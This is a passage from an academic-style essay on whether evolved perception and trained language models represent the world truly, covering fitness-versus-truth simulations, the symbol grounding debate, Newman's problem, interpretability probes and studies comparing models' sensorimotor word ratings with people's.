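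Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, had already tested the effect of many goals by simulation. Each population contained 1,000 agents that saw each of 11 quantities of a resource as one of two colours. The agents began with random colour assignments. In every generation they made 100 choices, each time working out which colour was worth more for the current goal. They then reproduced in proportion to their earnings, and each of an offspring's 11 colour assignments had a one in 1,000 chance of flipping. The researchers left out every goal for which more (or less) was always better, because those goals would trivially have favoured ordered percepts.

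With one goal, a veridical scheme ended up the most common in only 8% of the simulations, and in those the best payoffs happened to lie towards one end of the scale. This largely reproduced the earlier result, which is useful because Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues looked for a software package that would repeat the early simulations exactly and found none. The share of simulations in which a veridical scheme was most common rose to 12% with five goals, passed half with 200 and reached 97% with 2,000.

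An animal may not need the hundreds of goals these figures suggest, because the researchers drew the goals at random and many were alike. When they used just two goals and varied how much the payoff curves overlapped, veridical schemes won in every simulation with an overlap of about 10%, in 91% with an overlap of about half, and in only 10% when the goals were nearly identical.

The result is strong evidence against the claim that selection always eliminates veridical perception, especially since about 99% of the random starting schemes were not veridical. It is weaker evidence for Berke and colleagues' conclusion that people "perceive the world as it is", because a two-colour scheme counts as veridical if it has a single dividing line. Most of the agents that evolved under 2,000 goals could only tell roughly the upper half of the scale from the lower half.

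### A beetle that needs two senses

A creature with only one aim may also benefit from perceiving the world accurately. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, the philosopher Martínez models a bark beetle looking for a tree to live in. The best scent strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.2 for dark bark and 0.8 for light bark. The beetle can see the bark's colour, but its sense of smell has to sort scents into four signals without that information.

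If only one kind of bark existed, with the best scent in the middle of the scale, signals based on the payoff would score 0.67 and the best ordered signals 0.48. With two kinds of bark, ordered signals score 0.66, because the beetle can prefer the weakest scent on dark bark and the strongest on light bark. Signals based on both payoffs at once score 0.44, and signals based on only one score 0.40. Ordered signals score highest whenever the two best scents are more than about 0.15 apart.

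According to Martínez, neither scent nor bark colour alone shows how useful a tree is, so the beetle does best when its sense of smell signals the scent accurately and a later stage combines that signal with the bark colour to make the decision. But part of the gap in performance arises because the beetle with ordered signals reverses its preferences when the bark changes, while its rivals always prefer the same signal. Berke's simulations avoid this problem because every agent chooses the best colour for its current goal.

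### Hoffman's reply

*Exploring the interface theory of perception*, a reply Singh and Prakash wrote with Hoffman, considered several goals before either of these studies appeared. It describes two extremes. An animal could have a separate representation for every goal, which would suit each goal perfectly but take a lot of resources, or a single representation for all of them, which would take few resources but suit none of them exactly. The three authors expect evolution to produce something in between, with similar goals sharing a representation.

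In the foraging example, an animal with a separate set of percepts for each goal would earn 3.75 + 5.75 = 9.5, compared with 9.25 for one ordered set. The second set would be worth having only if maintaining it reduced the payoff by less than 0.25. So the reply is coherent, and the dispute depends on how far perception in real brains can change to suit the current goal. Berke and colleagues argue that human vision hardly changes. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. But they acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how far goals affect perception, and they make their conclusion conditional on the answer.

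The psychologist John Hummel raised a related objection, that an animal with veridical percepts would cope better if the best quantity changed from day to day. Singh and Prakash answer that interface strategies could adapt just as quickly. This would be true if the percepts themselves could change, but if only the animal's preferences could change, an animal with a single percept for quantities 1 and 8 could not start seeking 8 while avoiding 1.

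Worden gives the best reason to think that many goals share the same percepts, at least of space. Reaching, grasping, landing and dodging all depend on where things are, and an animal needs to do such things at every waking moment. Any distortion of space that helped with one would probably interfere with others. He thinks the fitness-beats-truth theorem applies to simple choices, such as which territory to enter, but not to the control of movement. His argument rests on plausibility rather than measurement, since his computer model shows how accurately a bee could locate objects from what it sees in flight, but not how accurately real bees do.

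### If objects are only icons

The strong form of the interface theory holds that shape, position and time are the wrong concepts for describing reality. Hummel argues in the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* that this position contradicts itself. The evidence that perception evolved comes from fossils, animals and DNA, which scientists know about by perceiving them. If all of these are icons that reveal nothing about the structure of reality, there seems to be little reason to trust a theory built on them.

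Prakash and colleagues reply that the argument needs only the abstract core of Darwin's theory, in which things vary, some variants do better and the successful ones persist. This core involves no assumptions about DNA or organisms. The reply keeps the mathematics consistent, but it doesn't explain why anyone should believe that human perception came about this way. The reasons to believe that are biological, as are the beetle and oxygen examples that make the payoff curves plausible.

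The argument might still be a problem for Hoffman's opponents. In this form, if science describes the world correctly, then evolutionary theory implies that perception does not. This works only if the implication holds for animals like humans, and the models with several goals give good reason to doubt that it does.

The psychologist Gary Lupyan adds, in the Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory*, that people have used their senses to measure the speed of light and discover planets around other stars, though selection never rewarded either. He suggests that perception may be "true enough". Singh and Prakash answer with another of their theorems, according to which successful prediction reveals only a minimum number of states the world must have. This may be logically right, since different worlds could produce the same experiences. But it would be equally right if perception had no evolutionary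 history, so it doesn't support the claim that selection in particular hides the truth.

### What survival pays for

Physical selection favours the distinctions that affect an animal's payoffs, as long as they are worth the time and energy they take, so it doesn't guarantee accurate representation. These distinctions match the world's structure more closely when the same percepts serve many different goals, or when an animal has to combine several sources of information. A dung beetle might get by with very little accuracy, while a primate that climbs, throws and hunts probably needs a great deal, mostly about objects roughly its own size. Selection gives no direct reason to expect accuracy about things that never affected survival, and whether the payoffs were worth pursuing is a separate question.

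The simulated foragers had no bodies and ate no food. Programmers wrote the payoff functions, and a program copied the agents with the highest scores. Percepts that preserved order still evolved when the goals were varied enough, so the pressure towards accuracy came from the variety of goals, not from anything physical about the selection. Dalla Riva applies his theorem to training by gradient descent as well as to natural selection, and other researchers have proved related theorems about agents trained by reward. But the simulations cannot show that an agent's percepts refer to food. The simulated quantities represent food only because the researchers interpret them that way, which is the parasitic kind of meaning that worried Harnad.

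## A language model trained only on text

Developers can train a language model on text alone. A program splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and uses the vectors so far to give every possible next token a probability. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that came next in the text more probable in that context. If the model gave that token a probability of *p*, the error is −log *p*, which researchers call surprisal. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69, and one given 1% has a surprisal of 4.6.

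This stage, called pre-training, never compares a sentence with the thing it describes. It can correct only wrong guesses about what somebody wrote, so it is doubtful whether the model's words and vectors refer to anything beyond other words. Specialists disagree about this and about whether such a model can understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing thought that text alone could be enough to give a model some non-trivial understanding of language.

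### An octopus on the telegraph cable

The best-known argument against such models is a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is good at statistics and learns to predict how one castaway will answer the other. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering in that castaway's place.

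The octopus handles small talk well. Then the remaining castaway sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so he repeats a reply that worked before, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally a bear attacks her. She has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and he has no useful answer.

The argument behind the story has three premises:

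1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language. Bender and Koller define it as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Someone who says "Open the window!" has an intention that concerns a window.
2. A language model learns only from form, meaning the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file.
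3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to learn the relation, however much of it there is.

It follows that a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

The second premise is true of pre-training but not of most chatbots, which developers also train on people's judgements of their answers. Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems trained only to predict strings. They also concede that computer code may include tests that pair inputs with outputs, which would give a suitably equipped learner "partial grounding".

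The third premise is the most disputed. Two of the octopus's failings seem to support it. He gives bad advice, and he couldn't pick out a coconut put in front of him. The prediction of bad advice has turned out to be wrong for language models. When Bender and Koller described the bear attack to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!", but current models give sensible advice about bears and catapults. Bender and Koller had argued that more text wouldn't help, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a model can generalise from text without memorising every exchange. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch, and ask whether the octopus's messages would mean anything even then.

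A text-only model has no senses, so it shares his inability to pick out a coconut, but this doesn't settle whether its words refer. People who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the prevailing view in philosophy of language is that speakers often refer to things they have had no contact with, through experts or a chain of earlier uses. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that language models may inherit reference in this way, just as people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him.

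The octopus would then be one more link in the chain. But a tape recorder also passes the name "Peano" along, and nobody thinks the recorder refers to him. Using a name must therefore involve more than passing it on, and it is unclear what that could be in a model.

### Meaning as a web of relations

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. They point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine could exist. They also argue that the set of things "postage stamp" refers to can't fix its meaning, because nobody who knows the term has thought of every possible stamp. A stamp might be made of glass, be bigger than a house, or exist only as an online record, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People instead know roughly that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have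 the letter delivered. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, here payment, letters and delivery.

Text could reveal these relations because human concepts produced the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produced. They also cite a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from measurements of only one. As evidence that models recover such relations, they mention that text-trained models reproduce much of the arrangement of colours, and that researchers have aligned the word vectors of two languages without being told which words correspond. Bender and Koller had admitted that if translation of this kind became as accurate as translation learned from paired sentences, it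 would seem to contradict them, though they added that accurate translation might not require understanding.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and agree that the octopus lacks some of what people know about coconuts. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) denies that even the word "and" means anything when a model produces it. Conceptual role theorists usually think of a concept's role as the part it plays in someone's reasoning and actions, and it is controversial whether a model's internal states play such a part. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more willing to grant that "and" means something when a model produces it, because its meaning may consist entirely in the inferences it allows. They point out that "and" is exceptional in this way, because it doesn't stand for anything in the world.

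### Newman's problem

Piantadosi and Hill also make the stronger claim that "possessing the appropriate relationships allows you to determine the reference". This claim faces a difficulty that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses it in *Twentieth Excursus* as a problem for theories on which descriptions alone fix what every word refers to.

Suppose the octopus knows that "heavier than" holds between "coconut" and "mango", between "mango" and "nail", and between "coconut" and "nail". He finds a pebble, an anchor and a shell on the seabed, and takes "coconut" to mean the pebble, "mango" the anchor and "nail" the shell. He takes "heavier than" to mean whatever relation holds between the pebble and the anchor, the anchor and the shell, and the pebble and the shell, and between no other pairs. All three of his sentences are now true. A pebble isn't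 heavier than an anchor, but he can't learn from the pattern of words that "heavier" has to do with weight.

The trick works for any number of things and relations. Let *f* be any one-to-one matching of the original things with new ones. For each original relation *R*, we can define a new relation *R*\* that holds between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) exactly when *R* holds between *x* and *y*. The new things then have the same structure as the original ones. There are six ways to match three things with three others, and more than 3.6 million ways to match ten with ten. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the world from a purely structural description except how many things the world contains.

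If structure alone determined what a model's states are about, even a consistent set of false claims would be true of something, and the model could hardly ever be wrong. This is a serious problem for any account of truth as well as reference.

One response is to exclude artificial relations like the one on the seabed. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that words refer, where possible, to the more natural of the available candidates, so "gold" refers to the element rather than to a category that mixes gold and fool's gold. Chalmers replies that speakers would choose the element if they knew the facts, which suggests that the preference for natural categories is already part of what they mean by the word. He concludes that something outside the theory must help fix reference. For instance, a few basic expressions could plausibly get their reference in some other way, and descriptions could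 then fix the rest. This resembles Harnad's proposal to ground the most basic words in the senses and use those words to define the others.

Experiments suggest that the outside help could be quite small. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026), a survey of models trained separately on different kinds of data, describes work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched words with categories of images using only the similarities among the words and among the image categories. With ten categories, they could try every possible matching, and got up to 100% right. A faster method that also used no paired examples classified images in a standard ten-category test with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

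Newman's problem doesn't arise in these experiments because the researchers supplied the images and decided in advance that similarity between words should correspond to similarity between images. A text-only model is given neither the images nor this correspondence, so the experiments show that structure can identify the right referents among given candidates, but not that structure alone makes words refer. Piantadosi and Hill's explanation of why text is informative depends on where the text came from.

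### Two routes from text to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière build on that history in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which circulated from 2023 and appeared in final form in 2026. They ask whether a model's states can refer without anyone interpreting them, and leave aside whether models understand anything. They take two conditions for this from mainstream theories of representation, including teleosemantics. The state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have been selected because it carries that information.

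They think the first condition is easy to meet. The things people write about influence what they write, so patterns in text carry information about those things. The model's link to them is indirect, but so is most people's link to enriched uranium, which they know about only from what others have said or written.

The second condition is harder to meet because pre-training selects a model's states for how well they help predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting text the model's proximate function. They argue that some states may also have an ultimate function that concerns the world, and they propose two ways a state could acquire one.

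The first runs through preference fine-tuning, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model to make the preferred ones more likely. Suppose these people care only about factual accuracy. They prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, and the adjustment strengthens whatever internal states led the model to say "Canberra". Over many comparisons, states persist because they carry information that makes answers true. Carrying that information becomes their function, and a false answer is a failure to perform it. A model can therefore refer to Australia and still be wrong about it.

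The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model has meaning, because pre-training produces most of the model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that ability and reference are separate. They argue that many simple organisms have states that refer, and that a small amount of training can introduce a standard of success the model lacked.

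That seems right, but the standard is less secure than their example suggests. Judges reward the answers they believe to be true, so if they all thought that Sydney was the capital, the same procedure would strengthen "Sydney". Where the judges are right, selection for truth and selection for agreement with the judges have the same effect, so the procedure can't determine whether the model's states are for tracking truth or for agreeing with the judges. The frog's fibres raised the same difficulty, since catching flies and catching small dark things had the same effect in its pond. When judges check answers against maps and records, agreeing with them is closer to being right, but the feedback still depends on the world only through the judges.

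Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's later blog post, asked how tuning a language model differs from tuning an industrial controller, whose settings people also adjust until it behaves successfully. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, the two may differ only in complexity, since a thermostat's reading can be wrong by its maker's standard just as a tuned model's answer can be wrong by its judges' standard.

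Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about the other route, which needs only pre-training. People can describe the same situation in a vast number of ways, so memorising descriptions is an inefficient way to predict text. A model with limited capacity does better if it predicts from internal states that track the situation itself. Training keeps these states because they reduce prediction error, and tracking the situation becomes their function. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen mainly in limited domains with strict rules, such as board games.

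Outside such domains, training a model to predict text can reward false statements. Suppose that nine in ten writers give the wrong date for a battle, and the context doesn't show whether the writer is one of them. A model that gives the wrong date a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1 has an average surprisal of 0.33, compared with 2.08 if the probabilities are reversed, so training would favour the common mistake. The model might still represent the correct date, because this would help it predict what historians write. Pre-training favours accurate states to the extent that the truth affects what people write and the model can detect when it does.

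If either route works, a model doesn't need images or a body to refer to things, and having them wouldn't be enough by itself. On this account, connecting a trained language model to a robot gives the model no new referents unless the robot's successes and failures then change the model.

### Inheritance or cheating

Floridi and colleagues argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it. They compare two ways of reaching a conclusion about the world. In the first, a person interprets a text and also has direct experience of the world. In the second, a person writes a prompt, a language model produces a string of tokens, and the person interprets the string. The model has no experience of its own, and it learns regularities in how people describe things rather than in the things themselves.

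They illustrate this with the sentence "snow is white". A person can use the sentence to make a claim, which is true if snow is white. They call what the model does "re-quotation", because it only rearranges quoted material, and any claim about snow comes from the reader. They agree with Piantadosi and Hill that models have systematic relations among their states, but deny that these amount to human meaning. In people, they argue, such relations depend on perception and on being accountable to others for what they say. They reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière that even a state that tracks the world does so parasitically, through people who had already connected their words to the world.

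Floridi and colleagues' definition of success reflects this dependence. For a user in situation *h*, let *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) be the set of propositions the user reads in the model's answer, and *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) the set an ideally informed person could draw from reliable sources. The answer is sound if every proposition in the first set is also in the second, and otherwise the model has hallucinated. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers, and it would have failed even if it had also stated the real policy. They believe such failures are inevitable, because a model without grounding can't distinguish a plausible statement from a true one.

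The definition measures agreement with human sources, not truth. They acknowledge that a model passes even if it repeats an error found in every reliable source. The definition fairly describes what training on text can achieve, but it concerns accuracy and doesn't show that the model's words fail to refer. An answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in Berlin is false only if it is about the Eiffel Tower. Floridi and colleagues can say that the reader makes the answer about the tower, while Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that the model's training does.

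The fact that the connection comes from other people can't be decisive either. Floridi and colleagues count reading reliable documents among the ways that people connect the word "Paris" to the city. If reading works for people but not for models, the reason must be something else that people have and models lack.

In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad argues that learning from words depends on learning from the senses, and that ChatGPT lacks sensory learning. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, a reply to Floridi and colleagues, he still holds that people ground their basic words through trial and error with real things and learn other words from definitions. Studies of dictionaries suggest that as few as 1,000 directly grounded words might be enough to define all the rest. A text-only model has none, so in Harnad's view it cannot learn from definitions as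 people do. He rejects the word "circumventing" for how models handle the symbol grounding problem and says they are cheating, with a superhuman database of crib notes written by people whose words are grounded.

He adds that a model can still ground words for someone else. A person who already knows horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a chatbot's definition, even if the definition means nothing to the chatbot. This is a good reason not to infer that words are grounded for a model just because its output is useful to people.

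The two sides largely agree about how models work but disagree about what grounding requires. Harnad defines it as the ability to pick out what one's words refer to, which a model without sensors plainly lacks. Coelho Mollo and Millière require a suitable history. The dictionary studies don't settle the disagreement, because they show how many words a person must already know to understand the others, not whether every system that refers must start that way. A text-only model's indirect history with the world seems enough to take seriously the idea that its words refer, especially after fine-tuning for accuracy. Harnad's point matters more for truth tracking. If a bridge closes tonight and nobody writes about it, a text-only model will go on treating it as open. A person who knows the bridge only from a guidebook will do the same, but she can go and check, which the model can't do.

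### Board positions inside a model

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that researchers should study models' internal representations before concluding that the models lack grounding. In an early example from 2023, Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. A player in Othello places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The model received the sequence of moves but not the rules or a picture of the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière use this example to support their pre-training route.

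Li and colleagues found that the model's internal states encoded the position on the board. Nanda and colleagues then found directions in the model's vectors that corresponded to "mine", "yours" and "empty" for each square, and used them to edit the model's state. For example, if a row contains one of the player's own discs, then an opponent's disc and then an empty square, the player may move to the empty square. If the middle disc is changed to "mine", this line no longer makes the move legal. In experiments of this kind, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This is much better evidence than being able to read the position off the vectors, because it shows that the model uses the information.

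Othello is an unusually favourable case, however, because the moves and the rules together determine the whole position. Old text, by contrast, does not determine whether it is raining now. It is also unclear which board the model's internal states are about. The transcripts could have come from players with a wooden board or from a program that never displayed one, and the model would have learned the same thing. The experiment shows that predicting text can produce an accurate record of a structure, but Newman's problem still applies, because the structure alone does not determine which things it describes.

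### Attention heads that link scenes to words

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism that connects a word with its surroundings. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes on what was happening. Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for its use in the notes and one for its use in speech, so the tokens themselves did not link "book" in a description of a scene to "book" in what the child said.

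The test used 100 common nouns, each in ten contexts that were not in the training data. In one context, the notes say that a child asked for a new book. The child then says "I love this", and the model has to predict the next word. The researchers measured the surprisal of the spoken word "book" before and after replacing "book" in the notes with each of the other nouns, such as "toy". The average difference shows how much the matching scene helps the model predict the word.

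In the two more capable kinds of model, including the transformers on which most chatbots are based, this difference grew throughout training. At first it was largest for words whose two tokens often appeared near each other. That relationship later weakened while the difference kept growing, so co-occurrence can't explain all of it. An older design that compresses everything it has read into a single running state showed almost no difference.

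Wu and colleagues traced the effect to certain attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They found heads in the middle layers that drew mainly on the matching word in the notes just before the model predicted the spoken one. After 20,000 training steps, they found about seven of these heads on average. Switching them off raised the surprisal of the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, which cuts its typical probability by more than half. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads made almost no difference.

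They repeated the experiment with photographs in place of the notes. The advantage of a matching scene was smaller but still clear. Switching off the relevant heads late in training raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, compared with 8.11 when random heads were switched off. They also found similar heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized model that processes images, but testing them systematically at that scale remains an open problem.

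These interventions show where the models connect a description with a word, and that their predictions depend on this connection. Wu and colleagues conclude that grounding can emerge in language models. But in the main experiment the "environment" consists of words, and they accept that the experiment can be seen as a study of how models bind symbols to one another. Someone who learned to match the entries of two Chinese dictionaries would have done something similar. The notes are linked to real books through an annotator who recorded what was in the room. If she had sometimes written "box" by mistake, the model could not have checked. Floridi and colleagues make a similar objection to the experiment with photographs, arguing that a photograph is also a representation made by people.

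On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, examining a model's internal states could never settle what they refer to. Suppose a developer fills an untrained model with random numbers that happen to match a trained model's parameters exactly. The two models would give the same answers and the same results in every experiment on their attention heads. Yet only the trained model's states would refer to anything, because nothing selected the other model's states. A little further training would begin to change that. People who find this as hard to accept as the claim that Swampman has no thoughts may prefer a theory based on what a state does now. Those who accept it need the training record as well as the parameters to determine what a model's states refer to, since only the record can show what kept those states in place.

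## Models given images and robots given bodies

Cameras and robot arms can supply information that nobody has put into words, and many critics of language models think text-only models lack this information. Some researchers have looked for this gap by comparing models with people on words that involve the senses and the body. Others have measured how well models predict what physical objects will do. The two kinds of results should be considered separately, because a model can differ from people without being wrong.

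### Rating words by smell, touch and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four language models to rate words from two collections of human ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words for qualities such as how pleasant or exciting they are and how easily they bring an image to mind. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 words for how strongly they experience what each word names through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. A rater might judge, for example, how much she experiences "flower" by smelling or with her torso.

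The researchers used seven of the Glasgow qualities, which they call non-sensorimotor, and all 11 of the Lancaster qualities, which cover the senses and the body. For the Lancaster qualities, they compared ratings of the 4,442 words in both collections. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were also trained on images.

They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and the people rank the words in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A model that rated every word one point higher than people did would still score 1. GPT-4 scored 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.93 for concreteness and 0.91 for how easily a word brings an image to mind. It scored 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm.

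But GPT-4 also scored only 0.64 for how exciting a word is, which is not directly related to the body. People disagree with one another more about some qualities than others, so a low score may be weak evidence about the model. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested whether each model resembled individual people less than they resembled one another. The table shows the number of qualities on which they found no such shortfall.

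| Model | Trained on images | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |

A third comparison used all the qualities in a group at once. "Pasta" and "roses" both smell strongly, but people's ratings as a whole put "pasta" nearer to "noodles". Xu and colleagues calculated the distance between every pair of words for each model and each person, then correlated the models' distances with people's. For the OpenAI models, the correlation was only about 0.02 lower for sensory qualities than for non-sensorimotor ones, but about 0.21 lower for motor qualities. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. The models therefore matched people less well on sensory and motor qualities in every comparison, but only the OpenAI models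 were clearly worse on motor qualities than on sensory ones.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may rarely write about which parts of their bodies they use, or knowledge of movement may depend on having moved. More detailed writing could fix the first problem but not the second, and we can't tell from the ratings which is responsible.

### What comes to mind for "justice"

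These models date from 2023. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by repeating an experiment in which people read an abstract word and list four properties or situations that come to mind. For "art", someone might list a painting, a concert, awe and creativity. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories (sensory and bodily experience, emotions and inner states, social life, and verbal associations), and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

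The first experiment measured what share of the answers for each of 293 abstract words fell into each category. Across the words, the best model's shares correlated with people's at only 0.38, while those of two separate groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. A second experiment with 235 other abstract words gave almost the same result, 0.37 against 0.92. The models listed more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. They mentioned sensory and bodily experience about as often as people did, but for different words. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models matched people no better than smaller ones.

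The models did much better when the researchers asked directly how strongly each of 751 nouns relates to colour, touch, emotion and 11 other dimensions. The best correlation with human ratings was 0.76, compared with about 0.87 between groups of people. Larger models did better. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78% of the human level when rating and 32% when listing. They had evidently learned a good deal about how these words relate to experience, but this knowledge had little effect on what they listed.

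Images probably wouldn't close either gap. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the qualities that people associate with sight, and the strength of this association explained about 70% of the variation in its gains. The figure was 26% for Gemini and PaLM 2. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its images, and OpenAI hasn't published the details. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4 in an additional test. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two more closely matched pairs, Qwen3 models with and without vision. In both pairs, the version with vision was no closer to people overall. In the larger pair, the text-only model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.70, compared with 0.52 for the model with vision. These pairs may also differ in other aspects of training, so the result doesn't show that images do harm.

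Text also carries information about how things look. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the text-trained model LLaMA 3 70B written definitions of objects and recorded the vectors it produced. They used the vectors to predict which of three pictured objects people had picked as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 43% for an older kind of word vector. This is compatible with the word-rating results, since a model can capture which objects are alike without capturing how much people use their hands with each one.

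### Is an unusual rating a mistake?

The instruction was to list whatever comes to mind, which has no correct answer. A model that lists "law", "fairness", "equality" and "rights" for "justice" is therefore not wrong, even though people might have mentioned anger or a courtroom. The correlation of 0.38 measures how closely the models' first associations match people's, not how often the models are wrong.

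Xu, Peng and colleagues had to change their instructions in a way that made the ratings closer to a test of accuracy. When they asked how much the model experienced a word through a sense or an action, it kept replying that it had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience it instead. A rating then amounts to a claim about people, which can be wrong. A model that rated "flower" near the bottom for smell would be mistaken about human experience, though it could still correctly explain which flowers have a scent and why.

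GPT-4's answers about grasping suggest that a model can have more of one of these two kinds of knowledge than the other. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.88 for grasping, compared with 0.66 for the Lancaster ratings of how much people experience a word through the hand and arm. The two sets of ratings aren't strictly comparable, but whether a person can grasp something depends largely on the object, while the Lancaster question is about the person.

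Perfect agreement with people would not guarantee accuracy, because the model would also judge the equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion to be unequal. To find out whether senses and bodies make a model more accurate, researchers need tests that check its answers against physical facts rather than human judgments.

### Brooks's robots and the return of the world model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made an early case for giving AI a body at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s. Many robots of the time used camera images to build a central model of the room, then planned a route in it before moving. This was slow, and the model went out of date whenever somebody moved a chair. Brooks instead connected sensors to motors through simple layers of control. In one robot, the first layer avoided obstacles, the second made the robot wander and the third steered it towards distant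 places.

Another robot from Brooks's laboratory, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. The arm's controller checked whether the wheels were turning and extended the arm if they weren't, so the wheels didn't have to send it a message when they stopped. The hand closed when something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Brooks argued that a robot like this does better to use the world as its own model. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) take him to claim that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that internal models only make it more practical to achieve.

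A robot without a stored map can't have an outdated one, and its next sensor reading corrects most of its mistakes. But it has very few states that could be true or false about anything beyond the range of its sensors. It could detect a closed bridge when it got there, but it couldn't plan a route around the closure from across town.

Most researchers who now want AI to learn from the physical world also want it to have a world model, which Brooks left out. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, proposed in 2022 that a machine should learn, largely by watching, to predict the results of its possible actions before choosing one. He thought it should predict an abstract summary of what happens next, not every pixel, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. The survey *World Models* (2026) says that such a system learns which aspects of the future are predictable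 and relevant.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" in her essay *From Words to Worlds*. She argues that text alone can't capture the kind of reasoning behind James Hargreaves's multi-spindle spinning machine, or behind the metal and wire models with which Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA (both examples reported by The Decoder). She argues that AI also needs models that generate three-dimensional worlds that obey physical laws. Li co-founded World Labs, which builds such models and bought the robot-simulation company SceniX in July 2026 (Li, Li and Casado, 2026, *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*).

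The historical examples show that people find physical models useful, but not that a machine must learn from them. Li also made a claim that researchers can test, which appears in the University of Virginia School of Data Science's *Spatial Intelligence*. She wrote that leading multimodal models, which process images as well as text, rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. She was describing the models of 2025, which had trained on enormous numbers of images. If she was right, images alone weren't enough, and performance depended on how the models learned from them or whether they could act.

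### What watching can teach

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, separates two kinds of prediction that a world model might make. A passive model predicts what comes next from what has happened so far. An action-conditioned model predicts what comes next if the agent does a particular thing. If *h* is the history so far, *o* the next observation and *a* an action, the two are related by

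*P*(*o* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*a* | *h*) × *P*(*o* | *h*, *a*),

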